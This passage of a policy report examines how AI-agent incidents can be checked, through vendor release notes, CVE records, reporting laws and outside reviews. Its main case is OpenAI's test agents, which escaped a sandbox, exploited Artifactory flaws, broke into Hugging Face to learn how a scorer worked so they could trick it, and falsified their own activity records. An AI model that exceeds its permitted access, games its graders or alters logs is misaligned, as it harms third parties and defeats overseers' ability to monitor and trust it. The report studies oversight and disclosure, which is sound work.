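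The count leaves out two collections of OpenAI reports because they cover troubling behaviour more generally. The first is the six reports from 16 September. The second, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes how failures during limited internal use of a long-running model led OpenAI to pause access. OpenAI published it the day before announcing its part in the Hugging Face incident.

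The testers and developers had the agents' logs. Only the researchers detected an incident from public evidence alone, by reading websites where agents had posted. None of the 12 cases became public because someone noticed a suspicious release note, code change or CVE record.

### Causes that leave no software record

Most of the known causes would not have led a vendor to release a fix. A case can have more than one cause, so Anthropic's three incidents appear in three rows of this table.

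| Cause | Cases | What happens to public software records |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environment | 4: Anthropic's three incidents, Meta, OpenAI in September, Kimi K3 (disputed) | The tester corrects its own settings, with no new version for anyone to install |
| Exposed or weak passwords | 1: Anthropic's three incidents | The victim changes the passwords |
| Flaw already public | None identified | The fix and CVE record already exist |
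| Flaw in a victim's internal service | 1: Anthropic's three incidents | The victim repairs its own system, usually without a CVE |
| Open website or permitted internet access | 3: DSEWiki, Wikimedia, AISI | Often there is no flaw to fix |
| Unclear | 5: Mythos Preview, OpenAI in November, the further websites, Medicare, Vanderbilt | Unknown |

Misconfiguration is the most common known cause of these incidents. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the test environments belonged to Irregular or used its systems, so correcting the error would not have produced a public release. A misconfiguration can also expose a model to software with real flaws, as happened when Meta's model exploited one in a third-party service. If that service runs only on its owner's servers, the owner could fix the flaw without publishing anything.

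None of the accounts of these 12 cases clearly identifies a flaw that was already public. The Hugging Face incident did include one, the Linux flaw that agents used against one of OpenAI's machines. When agents exploit a flaw that is already public, the only new public record might be an entry in a catalog of exploited flaws.

The Mythos Preview case might have involved a new flaw, since the model developed an exploit, but a flaw in a test environment that Anthropic never released would not normally get a CVE. The agents' attempts to exploit Wikimedia's note-taking tool failed, so they don't imply that the tool had a flaw or that anyone released a fix.

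### Incidents missing from the count

Nobody can calculate what share of AI-agent incidents these 12 cases represent, because the total is unknown. Anthropic found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. That rate can't be applied to other developers, whose tests and safeguards differ, but it shows how many runs a company may have to search to find a few incidents. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

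The list also depends on who searches and what they look for. Seven of the 12 cases concern agents that belonged, or apparently belonged, to OpenAI. Wikimedia's investigation focused on OpenAI's agents, and volunteers were following up a report about them. The list is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI has more incidents than its competitors. A developer that never reviews its old tests could have just as many incidents without any of them appearing on the list.

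People saw traces of several incidents at the time without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. DSEWiki's moderator deleted posts as spam, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, and a GitHub maintainer rejected suspicious code. Each incident would have looked like ordinary abuse. Many similar traces may still be in public logs, attributed to the wrong cause, or may no longer exist.

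METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or concealed their actions. The agent did both in 25 of them, but never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list. This conclusion covers only known cases, and an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to appear on such a list. Incidents may also go unnoticed when the logs are intact. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' break-ins from April onwards, but nobody recognised the break-ins as real attacks until July.

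## Why do vendors withhold details, and are the records becoming less open?

Since mid-September 2026, JFrog has put most of the details of new Artifactory releases behind a login, and in October it postponed naming flaws it had just fixed. Vendors have a serious reason to withhold details, because a detailed notice helps attackers as well as customers. But customers need the details to decide how quickly to update, and outsiders need them to check accounts of an incident.

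### How a fix helps attackers

A fix protects only the customers who install it. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can try to work out what was wrong with the old one, then attack customers who are still running it. An advisory makes this easier by describing the type of error and the part of the program that contained it.

In an opinion piece of 22 July, the security training company PentesterLab (2026) argues that AI has made this work far easier. Reading through a few thousand changed lines used to take so much skill and patience that many attackers didn't bother. Now they can ask a language model to explain a change in seconds, and if the answer is wrong, they can easily ask again. PentesterLab gives two examples from the preceding days, involving the code library Fastjson and the publishing system WordPress. In both cases, knowing that a flaw existed was enough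 for other people to build working exploits before the researchers who found it had published the details.

This is compatible with Loose and colleagues' finding that their best code-only model missed 80 per cent of security fixes at a low false-positive rate, because an attacker has an easier task. If a vendor announces a security release, the attacker knows that it contains a fix and has only that release to search. False alarms also matter less, because the attacker can check a guess by trying to exploit the flaw.

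### How quickly attackers act

Google's threat researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers exploited the flaw before the patch was released. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Google's security firm Mandiant, is based on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025.

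These figures are weaker support for secrecy than they seem. Zero-days lower the average, and withholding the details of a fix can't prevent attacks that began before the fix existed. If attackers exploited half of all flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would also be minus 7 days. Secrecy could help only with flaws exploited after the patch, and the mean doesn't show how many there are. Attackers exploit some flaws both before and after the patch. Help Net Security describes one that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day and three more exploited after the patches came out.

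The security company Rapid7 counted 7 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025 (*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026). Their share of disclosed flaws rose from under 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and many attacks never come to light. Still, more than 99 per cent of disclosed flaws had no confirmed exploitation, so most disclosures don't lead to a known attack.

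None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Rapid7 mentions it alongside automation and the growth of organised cybercrime. Most of the fall in Google's average had happened by 2024, when models were much less capable than they are now. But the data ends in 2025, before OpenAI's agents were exploiting zero-days in Artifactory, so it may understate how much AI helps attackers today.

### The Artifactory flaw of 28 August

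CVE-2026-82329 is a critical flaw that could let someone without a login become an administrator of an Artifactory server. MITRE's official record, *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), shows that JFrog reserved the identifier on 28 August and published the record four hours later. JFrog released the fix and an advisory the same day.

Fastly, which carries traffic for many websites and sells a firewall, counted attempts to exploit the flaw. The counts in this table come from its *CVE-2026-82329 JFrog Artifactory authentication bypass exploitation activity* (2026).

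| Date in 2026 | Attempts | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | None detected | JFrog discloses the flaw |
| 29–30 August | Single digits | |
| 31 August | About 75,000 | Security companies and researchers make nearly 98% of the attempts |
| 1 September | About 171,000 | A public exploit becomes available |
| 2 September | About 406,000 | CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws |

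Most of these attempts were not break-ins, and much of the traffic went to thousands of systems that the attackers hadn't checked for Artifactory. But some attacks on real Artifactory servers would probably have succeeded. The Stack's *JFrog Artifactory attackers are minting admin keys* (2026) reports that the security company watchTowr saw attackers create administrator tokens on its decoy servers starting on 1 September.

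Customers therefore had about four days to update before large-scale malicious scanning began. The scanning surged after the exploit came out, not immediately after JFrog's advisory. Withholding the advisory would have helped only if it had delayed exploit writers. The Stack notes that the changes in the patched version also pointed to the flaw. One case isn't enough to tell how much longer exploit writers would have needed without JFrog's description.

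JFrog's advisory illustrates the trade-off. It gives customers who can't update quickly a workaround, which is to change one setting. The workaround could protect them, but publishing it also revealed to attackers which part of the program to examine.

Other defenders needed the details too. Fastly wrote a firewall rule to block the attack and warned that installing the fix doesn't cancel administrator tokens that attackers have already created. It advised customers whose servers had been exposed to revoke every token issued since 28 August. A customer who knew only that a new version was available would have had no reason to revoke tokens.

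A long delay before disclosure doesn't guarantee that everyone will be safe, either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that on 11 September CISA added two older Artifactory flaws, CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. JFrog had fixed both in at least some release series months before it published advisories for them. The catalog doesn't show when the attacks began. If they began after the fixes, the delay was not long enough for every customer to update.

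### What customers and outsiders lose

Large organisations can't install every update immediately, so they have to decide which ones are urgent. In its advisory for CVE-2026-82329, JFrog told them that an attacker needed no login, that the default configuration was vulnerable and that the attack worked over a network. Customers with servers open to the internet could see that they had to act at once, while those with servers on a closed internal network had more time.

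Exact version numbers also matter. An expert quoted in SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release* advised customers, "Do not trust the update date alone." JFrog's 25 August release fixed four other flaws but still contained the exploited one, so a customer who updated that week could easily have felt safe.

Publishing the details also lets readers notice mistakes. JFrog's advisory lists 7.111.4 as the oldest affected version, but the CVE record includes every version before 7.111.21. A customer running a version older than 7.111.4 could see the conflict and ask JFrog which is right.

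Withholding a CVE identifier affects security scanners, which generally compare installed software with CVE records. It also keeps the flaw out of CISA's catalog. On 26 October, the day it postponed naming the latest Artifactory flaws, JFrog released a version of its scanner, Xray, that lets customers base security policies on that catalog.

Outsiders checking an incident account have even less to work with, since they can't ask the vendor for the private version. JFrog credited nobody for finding CVE-2026-82329, and The Stack notes that OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the flaw, so it is unclear how it was found. None of the public records links the flaw to an AI agent.

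Missing details can also mislead people. The Stack reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped through CVE-2026-66384, the cache flaw. OpenAI treats the use of that flaw as separate from the Hugging Face break-in, but the mistake is understandable because OpenAI had identified no other Artifactory flaw by number.

### What coordinated disclosure leaves unresolved

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor a set period to fix a flaw before the details are published. This works fairly well before a patch exists, when the details would help attackers much more than most customers.

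It is less helpful in deciding what to publish after the patch, when attackers can study the new version. Customers update at very different speeds, so no waiting period suits all of them. Publishing details early exposes the slowest to attack, but a long delay keeps useful information from the others, and capable attackers may find the flaw anyway.

The deadline also works only if someone outside the company is willing to enforce it. The Zero Day Initiative published the OpenAI Codex flaw after 63 days, although no fix was available. When a vendor's own staff find a flaw, no outsider is waiting to publish it. The same may be true when a partner finds the flaw and prefers to let the vendor choose the date.

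Coordinated disclosure mainly concerns flaws, and an advisory can follow the usual practice without mentioning that anyone exploited the flaw. JFrog's advisories for the flaws that OpenAI's agents used are an example.

A vendor could immediately publish a flaw's severity, the fixed versions and whether anyone had exploited the flaw, then set a date for releasing the technical details. PentesterLab's examples suggest that even a brief announcement gives attackers a reason to look for the flaw. But confirming exploitation tells attackers little more than a notice of a severe flaw already does, and it is very useful to customers and to anyone checking an account of an incident. The case for withholding that confirmation is therefore much weaker than the case for withholding a description of the faulty code.

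### JFrog's restricted release notes

JFrog's public notes for Artifactory became less detailed in September. This table shows the change.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Public release note |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 7.161.20 | CVE number, severity and a short description of the flaw |
| 8 September | 7.161.26 | List of ordinary bug fixes |
| 15 September | 7.161.29 | Instruction to log in or contact support |
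| 6 October | 7.161.32 | The same instruction |
| 26 October | 7.161.36 | Announces fixes for "several high severity security issues", without CVE numbers |
| 2 November | 7.161.40 | CVE numbers for four flaws in other companies' components |
| 3 November | 7.173.18 | Instruction to log in or contact support |

The restriction therefore appears to have begun with the 15 September release. That date is uncertain because JFrog could have shortened an entry after publishing it, and the page has no change history. For the newer 7.173 series, JFrog publishes only highlights and shows the list of fixed bugs only to people who log in.

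JFrog calls the new system a "secure and private release process" but doesn't explain in its notes why it introduced the login. It said it postponed the CVE details on 26 October to support responsible disclosure and "protect customers who have not yet upgraded". JFrog promised to publish the details after a "disclosure review" but gave no date.

The July incident may have influenced JFrog's decision to restrict its release notes, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. JFrog kept publishing detailed notes for weeks afterwards, and the first login-only entry came eight weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the incident. That entry came only 13 days after Fastly's attack counts peaked, so the attacks on CVE-2026-82329 are a more plausible trigger. JFrog might also have had commercial reasons or have planned the change before either event. In its blog post about the July incident, JFrog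 promises that it and its partners will "publish CVEs, and credit the researchers", and doesn't mention restricting release notes.

Under the new process, customers have to log in to get the latest releases as well as the notes. This makes the restriction more effective against attackers, who can't compare versions of the software without access to them, though an attacker with a customer's login still could. Independent researchers without a login lose access to both the description of a fix and the program itself.

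Withholding details may affect customers much less than outsiders, because JFrog offers detailed notes to customers who log in. It is unclear whether those notes included the CVE numbers for the October fixes. JFrog's *Distribution Release Notes*, for a separate product that delivers software to other sites, use almost the same wording to postpone the CVE details of fixes released on 26 October, and add that customers can log in for more information.

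Those notes also show that JFrog sometimes wrote very little about security fixes before 2026. It described an August 2025 release of Distribution only as containing "security fixes and 3rd-party upgrades". In June 2026, JFrog began releasing Distribution automatically and much more often, and told customers they didn't need to act on every release. A new version number is therefore now weaker evidence of an important change.

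JFrog announced that its October release fixed high-severity flaws, so the fixes were not silent. On 22 November, 27 days after the release, its advisory page still listed nothing newer than 28 August. That delay is close to the 25-day median that Imtiaz and colleagues found for open-source advisories published after a fix. It also doesn't break the CVE Program's 72-hour rule, which applies only once an authority has made an identifier public. But if the review continued for many months, customers and outsiders would have good reason to question whether it was still protecting anyone.

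JFrog has remained more open about flaws in other companies' software. On 2 November it named four, including CVE-2026-111497, the Brotli flaw that OpenAI's agents discovered. The identifiers for these flaws don't come from a JFrog disclosure review, so leaving them out of the notes would have hidden little from attackers.

### What other vendors are doing

It's not clear that vendors in general are becoming less open. PentesterLab writes that maintainers have tried for years to disguise security fixes by mixing them with renamed variables, reformatted code and other unnecessary changes. It expects this to stop working because language models don't get tired of reading. But it gives no figures to show how many projects do this or whether the number is growing.

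Other evidence suggests that the records are becoming more open. Linux kernel developers have issued far more CVEs since 2024, many numbering authorities now add extra details to their records, and Anthropic published an advisory in July for a sandbox escape in Claude Code.

These cases are too different to establish a trend in openness. The growing number of CVE records doesn't establish one either, because AI tools are finding more flaws, and a vendor could publish more records while disclosing a smaller share of its fixes. The clearest conclusion is that JFrog now publishes less about new Artifactory releases than it did in August.

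### Whether companies could change what the records show

If outsiders regularly used software records to check AI developers, the developers and their suppliers might start writing those records differently. The tools for doing this already exist and have legitimate uses, but none of the evidence about JFrog or the other vendors shows that a company has done it to hide an AI-agent incident.

PentesterLab suggests that maintainers may need "cover stories" for security fixes, such as presenting them as optimisations or routine cleanups, to mislead attackers until customers have updated. But a false explanation would mislead other readers too, and an outsider couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether the vendor was protecting customers or hiding an embarrassing incident. Giving no explanation would be better, since readers could at least notice that something was missing.

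A company could make its records less informative without lying. Credits are optional, so a developer could ask a vendor to leave out the developer's name. A vendor could also publish several fixes together, as many already do, making it harder to connect any one fix with a particular event.

However, an AI developer has limited control over what gets disclosed. In the July incident, JFrog wrote the records about the flaws, and Hugging Face published its own account. To hide a similar incident, a developer would need a vendor with its own customers to protect to cooperate, and would probably need the victim to stay silent. Outside researchers might still discover the flaw. The developer would have more control if the flaw were in its own product, because it would write both the incident account and the software records.

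Outside scrutiny could also make companies more open. A developer that expected outsiders to check its dates and version numbers would have a reason to get them right. Credits for finding flaws are good publicity, and a company caught disguising a fix could lose its customers' trust. These incentives may outweigh the temptation to hide things, but there is no data on whether they do.

Less informative records would make it harder to detect undisclosed incidents, and harder for a company that had no incident to reassure the public. In the earlier example, where vendors left 43 per cent of fixes unannounced, finding no security fix in the release notes lowered the probability of an incident from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent. If vendors left 80 per cent unannounced, the probability would fall only to about 44 per cent.

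## What do mandatory reports and invited investigators add?

A law can require a company to report an incident to a regulator, and outside investigators can examine the company's private logs. Both ways of checking an incident account depend less on what the company chooses to publish than public software records do. In 2026, both still had large gaps. A California official said the July incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, and researchers could investigate it only because OpenAI gave them access.

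### What the laws require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, starting 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. They must also tell affected users about the flaw.

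The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't give these developers a deadline in days, but its voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, does. Signatories have two days to make a first report about a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

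California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Both require frontier developers, which train models using very large amounts of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate lists four kinds:

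- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

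California's law and a similar one in Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | 24 hours | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA | Manufacturers' notices to affected users | Yes |
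| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Usually nothing | Yes |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No |

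Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or researcher can't request a copy.

The reports can be very short. The copy of SB 53's reporting rules on the legal website Counsel Stack lists four items: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could provide all four without naming the software that its agent exploited.

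### Whether the laws would have covered the July incident

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, the only reporting category that could still apply was the one for deceptive models.

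Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the incident met any part of that category's definition. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that, to judge whether these conditions hold, a regulator may need the kind of detailed report that the law is meant to produce.

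In a review published 16 days after Snow's statement, METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records to prepare for fooling an automated scorer. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. But it is debatable whether a test's scorer counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met.

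The same questions would have arisen under the RAISE Act had it been in force. But New York's new office can, by rule, add reporting or publication requirements to those in the Act. The state can also fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

The EU's AI Act is no clearer. It generally exempts research and testing on a model that its developer has not yet put on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so its part in the attack on Hugging Face might have been covered. The Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks, but lawyers could still disagree about whether this one caused enough harm to meet the Act's definition.

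The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the flaws in Artifactory, but its reporting duty began two months too late. It also defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. OpenAI owned the server and had not permitted its agents to take it over, but it's unclear whether an AI agent under test is a malicious actor. The Act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith security testing. JFrog could have relied on that exclusion, although OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack other programs rather than testing Artifactory.

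Suppose instead that an agent exploited a flaw in a supplier's product inside its developer's own test systems and went no further. This is roughly what happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't require a report, because nobody outside the company was harmed. The state laws would require one only if the agent's deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The supplier might have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, but only if the developer told it about the exploitation. An incident like this could therefore stay private even with all four laws in force.

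### What METR and Redwood Research could see

The invited investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, which outsiders can't get from public software records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI between 30 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had built on the package server. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

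OpenAI didn't pay for the review, but it provided free use of its models for the analysis, worth an estimated $400,000. It also set important limits:

- The review covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. It therefore left out the agents' activity in May and their later attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure.
- The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's response were out of scope.
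- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
- The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the unreleased model themselves.

Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who praised the review but said it barely addressed OpenAI's "organizational failures". For example, the review's questions did not cover OpenAI's decision to let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, although that decision fell within the period under review.

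What the investigators found also depended on how much time and data they had. By the end of their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained only 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They did not learn that agents had falsified records until the third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much larger set. To check how complete that set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that they had just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

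The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. This is a significant weakness, because Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and too readily adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

### What they found, and where OpenAI's account differs

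About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and the rest on Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat.

Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to generate the secret codes, or "flags", that would prove they had completed their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

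Published accounts differ on the agents' motive. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions", and its technical report also describes an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Their explanation fits the timeline better, because agents already had a way to generate the flags about a day before they found the Hugging Face login details. Some agents may still have wanted answers, so the two explanations are compatible.

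The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents succeeded in altering their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had disguised a command or its result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

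Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and both reports say the agents showed little interest in deceiving people. Still, access to records isn't enough to settle what happened if an agent can alter them. Investigators also need to know how the company made each record and whether the agent could have changed it.

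Some apparent disagreements arise because the companies counted different things. The review cites the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Agents might have found correct answers to some tasks in unintended ways, which would explain OpenAI's lower figure.

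The two reports agree closely on when events happened. For example, Wijk and colleagues date the discovery of the Hugging Face login details to about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's timeline gives 9:41. OpenAI supplied the data for both, and the review informed OpenAI's report. The match therefore shows that OpenAI described its logs accurately on this point, but it doesn't independently confirm the logs.

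OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the investigators published theirs. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their review is therefore independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not a general endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### CrowdStrike's private work

OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company that investigates break-ins. In a 29 July update, OpenAI wrote that CrowdStrike was among the advisers helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and how they had affected others. This work covered part of what METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave out.

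CrowdStrike does not appear to have published its own report. The technical report says that OpenAI brought in outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to help its lawyers and validate key findings, but doesn't say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. Companies often arrange investigations through their lawyers, partly because this can help keep the results confidential in later lawsuits.

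CrowdStrike's involvement gives readers some reason to trust the technical report, since a security company would risk its reputation by letting a client misrepresent its work. But it's weaker evidence than the METR and Redwood Research review, because those reviewers described their methods and doubts publicly, while outsiders know about CrowdStrike's conclusions only from OpenAI.

### Questions that public records could prompt

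A regulator or investigator could use gaps in the public records to decide what to ask. For example, those records don't establish which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running in May or which flaw let the agents out on 8 July. OpenAI's staff could probably answer both questions from internal records, but neither was among the seven questions in the METR and Redwood Research review.

An investigator could also compare JFrog's public release dates with private emails or copies of early patches to find out what JFrog meant by "a fully patched system". Redaction would be less of a problem for the release dates, because OpenAI had the right to remove only information that was not already public.

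Dates can also help a regulator decide when a reporting period began. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of the company's package server on 5 July. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act had been in force and had clearly covered the takeover, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got out again and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a day before OpenAI told the public. But if OpenAI had successfully argued that the reporting periods began on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

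OpenAI published these dates itself. If another developer did not, a CVE record crediting its staff could give the regulator a reason to ask when they found the flaw and whether an agent had exploited it. Such credits are weak evidence of an incident, but a private question requires much less evidence than a public accusation. The hypothetical detection method from earlier in this report, with a precision of 8 per cent, would lead a regulator to ask about roughly 12 fixes for every real incident it found. That might be a reasonable use of staff time, but it would not be reasonable to publish 12 allegations to expose one incident.

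Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Someone who had found only a suspicious fix would also struggle to date the incident or explain why it qualified.

A regulator also needs the power to demand an answer. State attorneys general have some of this power under other laws. CyberScoop reports that 15 of them wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation. These investigations could obtain documents that OpenAI didn't offer to METR or Redwood Research, but the public may not see the results for a long time.

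The anonymised yearly summaries will be less useful for checking a particular account, because readers may not be able to tell which company or product an entry concerns. They could be more useful for estimating how many incidents companies have kept private. But even an accurate count could leave out most AI-agent security incidents under the present definition. Mission Local notes that SB 53 also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki.

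### Proposals to report more

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or result from a safety or security failure. Companies would have to report these events even without harm or proof of deception. The requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and regulators could demand further details. An agent's takeover of a package server in a closed test environment would clearly qualify.

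The main objections to mandatory reports are the burden on developers, confidentiality and the risk of discouraging companies from looking for problems. A developer handling an emergency may not have time to write a detailed report, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report later. They would protect trade secrets and allow some reports to be anonymous. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reports by testing less.

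A wider reporting duty would also produce many more reports, some of them trivial. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This concern is fair, and it's a good reason to set a sensible threshold. But a threshold that excludes an AI system's unauthorised break-in at another company is too high to be much use for checking incidents like this one.

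OpenAI now supports a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers' safety practices, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 after critics called its concerns hypothetical. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July incident. Nobody can test that claim, and a yearly audit could easily have missed events that unfolded over two months. But the bill would have given auditors a right to examine the company, which METR and Redwood Research didn't have.

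METR has proposed deeper investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes requests to search a model's training data for similar incidents and to measure the effect of removing parts of that data. These investigations could show whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which the review did not examine, but they would be expensive and expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

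*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on flaws that outside users find in AI systems. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. A disclosure programme with a broad scope could have helped with the Codex sandbox flaw, which OpenAI rejected as outside the scope of its bounty programme.

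Developers would have to sort useful reports from many poor ones, and legal protection might cover people who misuse a system and then call it research. Sharing a flaw widely could also help attackers if the flaw affects several models and nobody can fix it quickly. Clear rules for researchers and confidential sharing would reduce these risks. But outsiders can report flaws only in systems they can use, and the model responsible for most of the July attack was available only inside OpenAI.
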